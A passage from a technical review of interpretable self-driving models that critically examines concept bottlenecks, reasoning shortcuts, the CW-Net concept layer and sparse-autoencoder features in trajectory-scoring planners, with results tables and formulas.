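where $J_c$ and $J_\theta$ contain the derivatives of the concepts and the weights. $L_\theta$ is the size of the difference between $\nabla_h f$ and $J_c^{\top}\theta$, so it penalises exactly the second part, the change in the weights. If a red light counts strongly towards "stop" in one image, it should also do so in a very similar one.

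The table gives the scores on BDD-OIA next to those of two networks by Xu and colleagues, which have no bottleneck.

| Model | Actions: mean F1 | Actions: overall F1 | Reasons: mean F1 | Reasons: overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| named concepts only (CBM) | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.292 | 0.412 |
| unnamed concepts only | 0.539 | 0.612 | 0.098 | 0.216 |
| named and unnamed concepts | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.342 | 0.522 |
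| Xu and colleagues, whole-scene features | 0.679 | 0.704 | 0.206 | 0.419 |
| Xu and colleagues, with object features | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.208 | 0.422 |

The nine extra channels raise all four scores. The gain in action scores comes mostly from turns, since the F1 for moving forward rises only from 0.795 to 0.803. Sawada and Nakamura compare their model with a row they call "Global", but the numbers in that row are from a weaker baseline. The whole-scene network in the fourth row is a fairer comparison because it uses similar features. The concept model scores 0.021 lower than that network on the mean action score and the same on the overall one, and it identifies the reasons much better.

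This model has no strict bottleneck because the weights come directly from $h$ without passing through the concepts. If the channel for "road is clear" output 1 on every image, its weight alone could determine the whole decision. $L_\theta$ discourages this only mildly, with a $\beta$ of at most 0.01. The discriminator adds to the problem because it covers all 30 channels, so training pushes the "traffic light is red" channel to encode information beyond whether the light is red, which is leakage.

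The action could also depend mainly on the nine unnamed channels. The paper doesn't report switching them off, but a test on bird photographs suggests this is possible. In that test, the researchers replaced more and more of the named concepts with unnamed ones while keeping the total at 112 channels. The channels matched the bird attributes less and less, but the error in identifying species hardly changed, so the model could identify the species without most of the named concepts.

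### What the heat maps show

Sawada and Nakamura used Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps, to see what the channels respond to. In their examples, the channels for "obstacle: car" and "traffic light is red" respond to cars and traffic lights. They take this as evidence against the claim of Margeloiu et al. that concept bottleneck models respond to the wrong parts of the image. The features under the concept layer evidently matter a great deal, because when an ordinary image classifier replaced the object detector, the heat maps no longer matched the concepts and the mean F1 for reasons fell from 0.342 to 0.16.

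The maps are limited evidence because there are only a few examples. One of the images for "traffic light is red" contains a green light. A map that highlights this light shows that the channel uses the right object, but not that it distinguishes red from green.

The unnamed channels are harder to interpret. One responds to a traffic sign, the traffic lights and the cars ahead at once, and the researchers describe such channels as entangled sets of concepts. All three are relevant to driving, so it makes sense that the channel helps. But an engineer who finds that it caused the car to stop still doesn't know whether it was responding to a sign, a light or a car.

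They also found images whose labels can't be derived from the picture. For example, two frames both have the reason "obstacle: car", but one allows only "stop" and the other also allows both turns. The full video might settle such cases, but using it would require much more labelling.

### Traffic sentences and steering angles

*Driving through the Concept Gridlock* uses video and needs no concept labels. Echterhoff and her co-authors, some of them at Toyota, asked the language model GPT-3.5 to list scenes that can occur in traffic, each starting with "a photo of". They asked first about general scenes, then about weather, road users, lane changes, highways and cities. They added descriptions that people had written for the driving dataset NuScenes and removed duplicates by hand, which left 643 concepts, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a steep hill sign".

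CLIP then scores how well each sentence fits each frame. Oikarinen and colleagues train a concept layer to imitate such scores, but here the scores go directly into a Longformer, a transformer for long sequences. To save computation, each frame exchanges information only with frames in a window of eight, while one summary token is connected to the whole sequence. The model uses this token to predict the steering angle, the distance to the vehicle ahead, or both.

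The researchers tested it on part of Comma2k19, which contains mostly highway commutes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and on 250 city scenes from NuScenes. Each Comma2k19 sequence had 240 frames from one minute of driving, and each NuScenes sequence had 20 frames from 20 seconds. They left out distances above 70 metres. The table shows the average absolute error, in metres for distance, but the paper gives no unit for the steering angle.

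| Input to the final model | Comma2k19: angle | Comma2k19: distance | NuScenes: angle | NuScenes: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no concepts (GapFormer) | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| no concepts (CLIP features) | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| no concepts (ResNet features) | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| all 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 300 random concepts | 0.43 | 0.60 | 2.27 | 4.01 |
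| 100 random concepts | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 48 random concepts | 0.30 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 24 random concepts | 0.38 | 3.48 | 1.49 | 1.85 |

With all 643 concepts, the model in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* does worse than GapFormer, an earlier cruise-control model that doesn't use concepts, in all four columns of the results table, although the paper calls its model competitive. With 100 concepts, it beats GapFormer in three of the four columns. The paper suggests that many of the 643 concept sentences are near-duplicates or describe details too small to see in 224-by-224-pixel images.

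The errors vary too erratically to show which number of concepts is best. On NuScenes, the distance error is 1.85 metres with 24 concepts, 0.02 metres with 48 and 0.51 metres with 100. The test set is only 25 of the 250 scenes, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary over repeated runs. The concepts can't add visual information to CLIP's image features, because each concept score is, apart from scaling, a weighted sum of the same 512 features. The drop in error from 7.95 to 0.97 metres must therefore come from presenting that information in a form that is easier to learn from, or from chance.

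The Longformer receives the earlier speeds, steering angles and distances as well as the concepts. A car's steering angle rarely changes much in a quarter of a second, so the model may predict it well from the last value while hardly using the concepts. Testing the model with the sensor history alone would show how much the concepts contribute, but the table doesn't include that test.

Crowd workers checked the concepts on 50 short videos per dataset. For each video, they saw the three concepts that most often ranked highest and counted the correct ones. By majority vote, at least one was correct in 94% of the NuScenes videos and 90% of the Comma2k19 videos. But individual ratings averaged only 1.75 and 1.57 correct concepts out of three, respectively, which means workers judged almost half of the concepts wrong.

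Even a correct concept may not explain the prediction, because sentences are ranked by how well they fit the image, not by how much they affected the output. In the study, short gaps went with sentences about nearby vehicles, and long gaps with "a clear view" or "at night". Those are plausible reasons, but the researchers didn't change a concept to see whether the predicted distance changed. They leave such interventions to future work.

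### When a pedestrian counts as a red light

BDD-OIA has labels for both actions and the reasons for them. Without the reason labels, a model might still learn the concepts from the action labels if it is given the traffic rules. Such models are called neuro-symbolic because a neural network predicts the concepts and logical rules derive the action from them. They can arrive at the correct action even when the concepts they predict are wrong.

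Suppose the rule is to stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road, and the training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". The model could learn the following:

| Scene | Correct action | Concepts the model reports | Its action |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear road | go | none | go |
| red light | stop | red light | stop |
| pedestrian | stop | red light | stop |
| red light and pedestrian | stop | red light | stop |

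All four actions are correct, so training doesn't correct the model, even though it has no working concept of a pedestrian. More images won't help, because the training set already contains every combination. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They define it as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but uses concepts that don't have their intended meaning. The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on towards the pedestrian.

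They also show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let $n_y$ be the number of concept combinations that lead to action $y$. The model can assign each of these combinations to any of the $n_y$ without changing the action, so the number of assignments that fit the labels is

$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}.$$

In the example, one combination leads to "go" and three lead to "stop", which gives $1^1 \times 3^3 = 27$ assignments. One is intended and the other 26 are shortcuts. With the rules that Marconato and colleagues wrote for BDD-OIA, the formula gives about $10^{903}$ assignments. This count assumes that every combination occurs and that the network can learn any assignment, but it shows that the actions alone do little to determine the concepts.

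The paper analyses several remedies. Applied to the example, they leave these numbers of assignments:

| Remedy | Assignments left |
|---|---|
| none | 27 |
| concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | $3^2 = 9$ |
| different combinations must stay distinguishable | $3! = 6$ |
| also learn the ambulance's actions | $2^2 = 4$ |
| concept labels for all scenes | 1 |
| a separate detector for each concept | 1 |

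The ambulance helps because it has to stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, so the model can no longer confuse a pedestrian with a red light when only one of them is present. It may still get the light wrong when a pedestrian is present, since both vehicles then stop whatever the light shows.

Separate detectors work if the output for "pedestrian" can depend only on pedestrians and the output for "red light" only on the light. This is easy when each concept has its own picture. In one experiment, models learned to add two handwritten digits from the sums alone, with all 100 pairs of digits in the training data. Between 83% and 100% of the successful runs learned a shortcut, but none did when the model processed each digit separately. The shortcuts reappeared when the training data included only 16 of the pairs, and one model reached an F1 of 99.3% for the sums but 0.2% for the digits.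 This remedy is difficult to apply to a car because a street image isn't divided into one picture per concept.

### Shortcuts on real roads

For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that guarantees that the actions obey the rules. It adds up the probabilities of all concept combinations $c$ that permit an action:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c u(y \mid c)\; p(c \mid x)$$

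Here $u(y \mid c)$ is 0 if the rules forbid action $y$ under combination $c$, and all permitted actions are equally likely. Under the rules, for example, the car can't move forward and stop at once, and the road is clear only if there is no obstacle. This is a stricter bottleneck than Sawada and Nakamura's because the input affects the action only through the concepts.

| Training | Actions: mean F1 | Concepts: mean F1 |
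|---|---|---|
| action labels and rules | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| the same, plus an entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| the same, plus concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| the same, plus both | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| concept labels only, rules applied afterwards | 64.8% | 60.3% |
| Sawada and Nakamura's model | 70.8% | 62.1% |

(The last row is higher than in Sawada and Nakamura's own table, so the two papers apparently calculate the mean F1 differently.)

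The model that learns only from actions and rules is the worst at predicting concepts, but it predicts actions better than any DeepProbLog variant with concept labels. Someone who compared these models only by their driving decisions would therefore choose the one with the least accurate concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts regardless of the true combination, much like the model that predicts a red light in every "stop" scene.

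The entropy penalty pushes the model to predict each concept as present about half the time. This discourages it from using one concept for everything, but it is a poor assumption for rare things such as riders. Concept labels work better, raising the concept score by 21 points and lowering the action score by about 3. They failed for left turns because many images that allow one are labeled as having none of the necessary reasons. With a score of about 60%, many concepts are still wrong, and better labels might matter more here than a better training method.

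A supervised semantic bottleneck avoids this kind of shortcut because people labelled its concepts and the concept layer is frozen before the later layers train. Training on the driving task also cannot redefine the CLIP scores in the model by Echterhoff and her co-authors, though CLIP's own mistakes remain. The unnamed channels in Sawada and Nakamura's model can still change meaning during that training.

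### Later work

These scores date from 2020 to 2023, and image features and language models have improved a lot since then. Better features should make a red light easier to detect, but they don't remove the shortcut, which comes from the rules and the missing labels. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides generated 3D traffic scenes for studying the problem and concludes that concept labels are the only general and certain remedy, but are rarely available.

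One alternative is to accept the shortcuts but lower the model's confidence in the concepts they affect, as *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) does while keeping the model's actions accurate. In the example, the model would ideally be sure that it must stop but unsure whether the cause is a light or a pedestrian. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) instead tries to prevent shortcuts by having the model compare its input with typical examples, called prototypes, and reports better concepts on BDD-OIA. Shortcuts also occur in models without fixed rules, and *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, covers them in concept-based models.

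Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*, reverse the order of a bottleneck. Their network predicts the action first, then uses it together with the image features to predict the reasons. They argue that a system can't explain a decision without having that decision as an input. They also propose a joint F1 score that requires both the action and the reason to be correct, and list 33 action-reason pairs that make sense together, such as "stop" with "obstacle: person". The joint score is a useful addition because separate scores can both be high even if the correct actions and the correct reasons are in different images. But correcting a reason can't change the action in this design. The reason predictor can also use "stop" to predict "red light" at a junction without detecting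 the light's colour, and the joint score will count that prediction as correct whenever the light is red.

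## Concepts in planners that score trajectories

The networks trained on BDD-OIA choose among four coarse actions. A planner has to be more precise, because "turn left" doesn't specify how sharply or how fast to turn. Many planners therefore generate a set of candidate trajectories, which are paths with a time attached to each point. They score each trajectory, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

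Just before scoring, such a planner represents each trajectory as a list of numbers, and the score depends only on that list, which makes it a natural place for concepts. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, inserted a layer of named concepts between the list and the score. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on these lists and then named the features it learned.

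### How the planner chooses

Kenny and colleagues, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, used an experimental Motional planner. It works as follows:

1. The perception software turns the sensor data into a scene description $s$, which contains the road users, the map and the route.
2. An encoder $H$ condenses $s$ into a list $h$, and a generator $G$ proposes trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$.
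3. A second encoder $E$ combines $h$ with each trajectory into a list $z_i$.
4. A reward layer $R$ turns each $z_i$ into a single number $r_i$, and the planner picks the trajectory with the highest.

$$r_i = R(E(h, \tau_i)), \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i\, r_i$$

The planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what people did. A high reward $r_i$ means a human driver would probably choose that trajectory. If braking gets 4.1 and driving on gets 3.7, the planner brakes, but we can't tell why from the two numbers.

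### A concept layer before the reward

The concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, removes $R$ and puts two new parts in its place, a concept classifier $C$ and a new reward layer $R'$:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i)$$

The concepts are types of driving scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". $H$, $G$ and $E$ stay frozen while $C$ and $R'$ train together. $C$ learns from scenario labels, and a cross-entropy loss over the candidates' rewards trains $R'$ to pick the same trajectory as the original planner.

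CW-Net's training target is the planner's choice, not a human driver's, so it also learns to copy the planner's mistakes. An engineer wants this because the goal is to explain why this particular planner brakes.

Unlike the concept layer of a supervised semantic bottleneck, $C$ isn't frozen while the part after it trains, so training to reproduce the planner's choices can also change the concept values.

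### Similar driving with unreliable concepts

The researchers tested CW-Net on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car's movements affect what it encounters next. The original planner was competitive with the top entries to the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a stop. In the paper, every driving metric with CW-Net stayed within 1% of the original planner's. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), a company article by one of the paper's senior authors, instead presents the 1% as the result of a comparison with top driving algorithms.

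The concept predictions were much worse. On held-out data, mean accuracy was 54%, precision 23%, recall 77% and F1 0.31. On average, more than three in four reports of a concept were false alarms. "Close to cyclist" had an F1 of 0. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the classifier learned from 130 million labelled scenes and identifies concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The 2024 figures don't support the claim about accuracy. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, and The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* still notes concept errors in the paper's supplementary results.

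The planner can drive as well as before even though it decides from concepts that are mostly wrong, probably because the scenario labels describe only the scene, which all candidate trajectories share. If $c_i$ contained only the scenario type, it would be the same for every candidate, and $R'$ could not choose between them. The choice must therefore depend on how the concept values differ between trajectories, and the labels do little to determine those differences.

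Suppose that the reward is twice the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" minus the value for "close to another vehicle":

| Trajectory | Stopped vehicle: value | As shown to the driver | Close vehicle: value | As shown to the driver | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | 3.0 | 95% | 1.0 | 73% | 5.0 |
| drive on | 2.6 | 93% | 1.4 | 80% | 3.8 |

For example, a planner may brake while the display shows a 95% probability of a stopped vehicle, when the display would have shown 93% if the planner had driven on. The choice then depended on a difference of a few percentage points between the two trajectories, and the concept names do not explain that difference. Some such differences are legitimate, since one trajectory may pass closer to a cyclist than another. Others could carry the information $R'$ needs to reproduce the original choice, which would be leakage.

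Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the rewards depend only on the concept values. They are right, and this is an advantage over captions written after the fact. However, a concept value may still depend on something other than what it is named for.

### Three incidents in a real car

To run the planner on the road, the researchers used a wrapper that Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues built at Motional (*Lab2Car*, 2024). The wrapper converts a rough trajectory from any planner into one that is safe, comfortable and physically possible for the car, so engineers can test planners that don't guarantee this themselves. The car's movement can therefore differ from the planner's choice, and CW-Net explains only the choice.

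An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher also in the car. A screen showed a map with the detected objects, the planned trajectory and that trajectory's concepts as percentages. According to the 2024 paper, all tests took place on a closed course or a private lot, but Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas.

In one incident, the car kept stopping just short of a pick-up and drop-off area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further away from some parked vehicles, the concept's probability fell and the car set off again. This supports the displayed explanation, although moving the car may have changed other things in the planner's input. The concept was a useful indicator, but the researchers used a variant of CW-Net in which the concepts run alongside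 the reward layer instead of feeding it, so the decision did not have to depend on the concept.

A better test came from another spot, where the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone and the driver blamed the cone. Shortly before each stop, the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. After aligning the runs with and without the cone in time, the researchers measured a distance of 1.12 between the concept curves and 1.6 between the speed curves. The average distance for random events was over 200.

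Removing the cone rules it out as the cause of the braking, but doesn't establish that the stopped-vehicle concept was the cause, because the other concepts also feed into the reward. The researchers could test this by replaying the recording with only that concept's value lowered and checking whether the planner still picks a stopping trajectory. In the incidents, they changed the scene but didn't change the concept values directly. They also acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it detects a stopped vehicle. An engineer therefore faces much the same problem as with the beacon, where the bottleneck couldn't reveal why the "skin" channel was high. An earlier design by some of the same researchers compared each situation with specific example scenes, and they suggest combining those examples with the scenario types.

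The third incident involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over several runs and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis supported this caution, finding that the perception software had detected the cyclist but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. The car stopped because its built-in safety rules overruled the planner.

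This is the most striking of the three cases because good behaviour concealed a dangerous planner. But the evidence from the display was weaker than the outcome suggests. A concept with an F1 of 0 on held-out data stays low whether or not the planner takes cyclists into account, so the low reading alone couldn't show whether the planner ignored cyclists or the classifier failed to detect them. Kenny and colleagues suggest that the concept may have failed because its training included too few scenes with cyclists or because the loss function gave rare concepts too little weight. Analysis of the planner's inputs settled the question, and the low reading was useful as a reason to investigate.

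### Does it help people?

The researchers then showed the three situations to 120 people online. One group read CW-Net's explanation for each situation, and the other read a generic explanation. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief, for example that the cone had made the car stop. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

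That is a large effect on a narrow question. Participants who read that the car had detected a stopped vehicle became less inclined to blame the cone. MIT News describes the result as a better ability to predict how the car will behave, but participants in the 2024 study reported their agreement with a belief and did not make predictions in new situations. Kenny and colleagues also chose the three situations because the explanation had been valuable in them. With a precision of 23%, a driver would often see a wrong concept, but the study includes no case in which a wrong concept misled the driver about the planner, so it does not show whether people can recognize a misleading concept.

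The project page calls CW-Net a proof of concept, limited to a few scenarios and one type of planner. It adds that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and that a production display would have to avoid distracting them. The Rundown AI repeats these limits.

There is little good evidence on whether concepts improve people's decisions, a question that also arises in other fields. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) identifies only two earlier studies that measured performance properly, with 15 and 13 participants per condition. Its own two experiments had 705 participants in total. In one, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and in the other, they assigned photographs to one of two sparrow species. Each person judged ten items, chosen so that the CBM was right on exactly eight. The table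 shows the share of correct answers.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| its label | 81% | 79% |
| its label and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| the same, with concepts people could edit | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people given concepts did better than people without any help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. The abstract's claim of an advantage over AI support without explanations rests on a smaller comparison. In the sparrow experiment, 30 of the 86 people who could edit concepts never did so. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, against 79% for the label alone, which is just significant (p = 0.049). However, people who edit may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding people who never edited made no comparable difference in the email experiment. That weakens the objection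 but doesn't remove it, because careful looking might help more with birds than with emails.

The results for the model's mistakes are more relevant to a safety driver. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw only its label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. The concepts apparently gave them grounds to disagree. Participants also edited mostly where editing was needed. With the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. They answered correctly in 88% of trials with at least one edit and 79% of trials without edits. Editing didn't help with the emails, where whether a message conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion.

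From this, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help if the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people interact with them. A car meets these conditions only in part. A driver can easily check "close to cyclist" through the windscreen, but has only seconds to do it and cannot edit the concepts on CW-Net's display. The sparrow experiment used only photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible, and the researchers checked every label by hand. They suspect that poor concept detection reduces trust in a model. Slightly lower trust can help a safety driver, as in the cyclist case, but drivers may learn to ignore a display that is wrong most of the time.

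### Looking for concepts in a finished planner

CW-Net requires scenario labels, so it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Motzkus and Bernhard, of the car-parts maker AUMOVIO, start with the finished planner instead. They examined two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad, which score candidate trajectories and plan from camera images, the car's own motion and a route command. iPad predicts one overall score, while GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the score, such as progress, collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights.

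The researchers work on the list of numbers $x$ directly before the scoring, which corresponds to $z_i$ in CW-Net. Their SAE rewrites it as activations $a$ of $m$ features and then reconstructs it from them:

$$a = \text{TopK}(E(x)), \qquad \hat{x} = D\,a, \qquad L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} \lVert x_p - \hat{x}_p \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the SAE's encoder, $D$ is the dictionary, with one direction per feature, and $N$ is the number of training examples. TopK keeps the $k$ highest activations and sets the rest to 0. With $k = 2$, the values 2.1, 1.4, 0.3 and 0.2 become 2.1, 1.4, 0 and 0. The reconstruction loss pushes the SAE to keep the information in $x$, and the limit on active features pushes it to find directions that are useful on their own. Neither uses labels, so the features are named after training, as in an unsupervised semantic bottleneck, but in an SAE many features can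 be active at once.

Some features may never reach the top $k$. They then contribute nothing to the reconstruction and so receive no signal to improve. To revive them, Motzkus and Bernhard add a second term that rewards higher values before the TopK step, for features that have been inactive for a set number of steps:

$$L_{\text{revive}} = -\lambda \sum_{i \in \text{inactive}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} a^{\text{pre}}_{p,i}$$

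They trained SAEs of several sizes and types for GTRS and inserted each one into the model, so that the scoring heads received $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. The driving score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), where higher is better. It comes from the NAVSIM benchmark, which evaluates trajectories on recorded drives. The table lists the plain TopK versions.

| Features | Active at once | Variance of $x$ explained | EPDMS |
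|---|---|---|---|
| no SAE | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

They chose the version with 256 features, none of which were dead. It had the features that best tracked the car's speed, acceleration and route command. Larger dictionaries spread this information over more features and risked memorising individual drives, because NAVSIM contains many scenes from the same drive or place. A variant that builds its features from typical data points scored only 0.151, and they suspect that memorisation affected it most.

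In the last column of the table, the driving score falls from 0.485 to 0.418 when the number of active features rises from 64 to 128, even though the reconstruction improves. The SAE with 128 active features still scores 0.028 higher than the original model, although it was trained only to reconstruct its input. Small errors in $\hat{x}$ can evidently change which trajectory the planner selects, for better or worse, which makes later changes in the score harder to interpret.

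The chosen SAE's readability is also limited, because 64 features, a quarter of its dictionary, are active for each candidate trajectory. By comparison, the SAE that Wittenmayer and colleagues used for segmentation has about 12 active features out of 8,192.

### Naming the features

Motzkus and Bernhard interpret a feature by collecting the scenes in which it is most active and looking for what those scenes have in common. To save work, they also group features that tend to be active together. One group responds to intersections and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and a third to straight roads. Several features respond to a car ahead but differ in their sensitivity to its distance, type or colour.

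Heat maps provide a second source of evidence. The method for producing them starts with the score of the chosen trajectory and distributes it backwards through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution. For example, if an output has a relevance of 8 and two units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. At the SAE, the method keeps only one feature's share and traces it back to the camera image.

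In one scene, two features highlighted the car in front, apparently at two different moments. Another feature, active for yellow road markings at left turns, counted against the chosen trajectory, which went straight on. Ranking features by activation can thus give quite a different order from ranking them by influence.

The researchers acknowledge that the feature names are uncertain, and they consider a complete dictionary with a clear meaning for every feature generally infeasible. A feature for lighting or colour has no specific location in an image, so a heat map can't show it well. In GTRS, the heat maps also tend to highlight the image centre because of how the network processes its wide input, and this can hide the real signal.

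Removing inputs produced a more solid finding. Without the rear camera, iPad's feature activations didn't change, and there was no measurable gradient from the prediction to that camera. The model had learned to drive without using it. Engineers can use this result without relying on the feature names.

### Which features affect which score

To connect the features to the scoring heads, Motzkus and Bernhard use patching, which replaces a feature's activation with its average and compares the outputs. Doing this for every feature is expensive, so they begin with an estimate based on the gradient. For head $h$ with output $f_h$ and feature $i$ with average $\bar{a}_i$, it is

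$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial a_i}\,(a_i - \bar{a}_i).$$

This attribution patching needs only one backward pass per head. For the features with the highest estimates, they then make the replacement and measure the actual effect:

$$I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\bigl|f_h(a) - f_h(a^{(i \leftarrow \bar{a}_i)})\bigr|\,\right]$$

The estimate can be far off when an output is near its limit. Suppose a head applies a sigmoid to a single feature, whose activation is 5 and whose average is 0. The sigmoid is almost flat at 5, so the estimated change is only 0.03. Actually replacing the activation with its average lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.50, a change of 0.49. The second step corrects such errors only for features that pass the first, so a feature with a large effect could be missed. This is a realistic risk for GTRS, because its traffic-light score is nearly always close to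 the maximum.

The features for a car ahead influenced all the heads. They should influence the scores for progress and collisions, but one of them, feature 58, also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, since a car close in front often means that there is a junction with a light. If so, the planner scores compliance partly by the car ahead and might give the wrong score at an empty junction with a red light, a case they didn't test. When they repeated the analysis for trajectories likely to hit the car in front, the same features affected the collision heads much more strongly, which is reassuring.

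They also found a problem with how these planners define their scores. The traffic light head gives its highest value when there is no violation, which includes every scene without a traffic light. Methods that trace high outputs back to their causes then have nothing to find. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend that future models predict violations and invert the value afterwards.

### Switching three features off

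Once engineers know a feature's influence, they can set the feature to 0 in every scene without changing the planner's weights. Motzkus and Bernhard did this with feature 177, which had a negative influence on several heads, and with features 59 and 71, which were closely correlated with it.

| Score | With SAE | Three features off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
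| driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| no at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The modified planner also beats the original without an SAE by 0.069, which is impressive for a change that requires no retraining. The gain in the traffic light score is negligible, although the introduction lists it among the measurable improvements.

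The gains came with less progress. In the researchers' examples, the planner chooses slower trajectories that stay in their lane over fast, risky ones. Simply giving less weight to GTRS's separate progress head might have had the same effect, but they don't report that comparison. They also don't report switching off three random features. That control would help to show how much of the gain is due to these particular features, since merely inserting different SAEs moved the score between 0.418 and 0.552.

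Motzkus and Bernhard don't name the three features either. They selected them by their effect on the heads and don't say what feature 177 responds to. The experiment therefore shows that an SAE can provide features that are useful to switch off. An engineer who has to justify the change would still want to know what the planner no longer takes into account, and in which rare scenes it might need that information. Tests in NAVSIM can't fully identify those scenes, because other road users in its recordings don't react to the car.

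### Labels before training or names afterwards

Both methods work on the same layer, and an engineer could apply either to a planner that already exists. What they require and what they offer differ considerably:

| | CW-Net | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| concept labels needed beforehand | yes | no |
| names | fixed before training | found afterwards, for some features |
| score depends on | named concepts only | all features, including unnamed ones |
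| parts to train | concept classifier, reward layer | SAE |
| effect on driving score | under 1% | from 0.524 to 0.497 |
| tested | in simulation and in a real car | on recorded drives |

Only CW-Net forces the whole decision through named concepts. All the information can also pass through the SAE, as it does when the scoring heads receive $\hat{x}$, but much of it then passes through features that nobody can name. If engineers use the SAE only for analysis and leave it out of the car, the part of $x$ that it fails to reconstruct still affects the scores, so the explanation describes a slightly different planner from the one that drives.

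CW-Net had a channel for cyclists because someone had included them in its list of concepts, so engineers could notice when it failed to activate. An SAE trained on the same planner would probably have had no cyclist feature, since the planner received no suitable input about cyclists, and an engineer would have had to notice that it was missing among hundreds of other features. But no list of scenario types would have included a feature like 177, so CW-Net would have had to represent its effect as "close to another vehicle" or some other concept that doesn't fit.

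### Other readable planners

Work on sparse features in driving models is still new. Motzkus and Bernhard knew of no other method for finding concepts inside end-to-end driving models. By October 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) had applied sparse feature learning to a model that generates its own trajectories and selects one with a learned scoring head. It criticizes earlier designs for making a planner readable by adding outputs, such as predicted motion of other vehicles, captions or reasoning in words, without identifying the internal features that decide the trajectory. Tomov similarly argues that natural-language explanations can be easy to understand but inaccurate.

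In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) change the network's internal features but don't name them. They add a loss that rewards feature maps for responding to different regions of the image, so that heat maps become more specific. In the CARLA simulator, the share of relevant objects that the heat map covered rose from 9% to 30% in one town. The driving score on a set of test routes rose from 53.1 to 61.9, and red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre. Stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14 per kilometre, which Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute to the car's higher speed. The heat maps can show that the network responded to the region around a cyclist, but not whether it detected a cyclist there, which CW-Net's display was meant to show.

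## Running and approving concept layers in a car

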